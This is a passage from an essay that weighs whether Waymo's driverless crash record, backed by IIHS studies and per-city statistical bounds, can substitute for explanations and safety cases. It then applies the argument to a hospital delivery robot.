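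| It notices when it has lost its position | 300 past failures, all flagged | Glass walls, which the old wards didn't have |

The claims depend on one another. The proof about slowing down won't protect a patient in a wheelchair if the robot doesn't detect her, so the hospital should test whether the robot detects wheelchairs before paying for more proofs. Chance and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which agreement between different methods raises confidence, but caution that this may not be enough for systems that work in very varied surroundings. The hospital should therefore begin with a supervised week on the ward and compare the robot's behaviour with the forecast.

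### Is a long safety record enough?

Many people would regard most of this work, especially the demand for explanations, as unnecessary for a robot that has proved itself in use. A safety record measures what people care about, which is whether anyone gets hurt. Explanations can be false, and the text a driving model produces may have no effect on where the car goes. People also ride with human drivers who couldn't say why they braked when they did. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

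Waymo's record is the best test of this argument. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (about 3 instead of 58).

Outside researchers also find a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps in those years, whereas human drivers often didn't report them, so the researchers read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left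 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their method requires judgement, but it differs from Waymo's own, and the agreement between the two makes it hard to attribute the reduction to how the company counts crashes.

The cars were empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, fell by about as much as injuries. The company is probably right that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

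Comparing crash records requires knowing the mileage. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. No US rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because Waymo publishes its figures voluntarily. Outsiders have no record to examine for most other robots.

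The record supports a forecast that Waymo's cars will continue to injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. For a passenger in Phoenix deciding whether to get in, that matters more than any explanation of how the car chooses its lane. But the record is much weaker in new places. The table covers the three areas where Waymo had no crash with a serious or fatal injury. The last column gives the highest rate of such crashes compatible with that result at 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by the number of miles.

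| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Even 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a very serious crash can't rule out that Waymo's cars have such crashes as often as human drivers do. Less serious injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, and Waymo's rate for these in Atlanta is already 87% lower than the human rate. Early results can also make the cars look more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have.

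Deaths are rarer still. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in about 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had only about six in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

The record also leaves out whole categories of driving. Waymo's comparison covers no freeways and no cities with appreciable snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo pools all its software releases because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for reliable statistics, so the record can't show whether a new release is as safe as the one before. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies, and that crashing less often than humans, some of whom drive drunk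 or distracted, does not make a vehicle "safe". IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as sufficient either. It describes crash data as a check after the fact, and uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, with evidence and acceptance criteria set out before the cars go on the road. It had to work this way from the start because it had no data from driverless operation when it launched its first driverless car.

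An investigator also can't work out from a crash rate what to fix. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type in which its advantage over human drivers is smallest. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions that Teoh and colleagues studied, the other driver ran into the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo ran into the other vehicle twice. The cars may brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, or those drivers may have been inattentive. The remedy depends on which it is, and an investigator needs the logs and the reasons for the braking to find out. Exponent identified a fault from a single crash by working out why the Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian, whereas finding it from crash rates would have required more victims. Cruise then had to correct the fault in all 950 cars.

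The argument from track record therefore works for a large fleet that publishes its mileage and stays on familiar roads. A regulator could reasonably let such a fleet keep operating even if nobody can explain every manoeuvre. Most robots will never have such a record. If a hospital delivery robot covers 10 kilometres a day, 1,000 of them would need about 120 years to match Waymo's distance, and their software would change many times in that period. A hospital that has to decide next month whether to use the robot has only a few hundred trials and whatever it can find out about why the robot stops.
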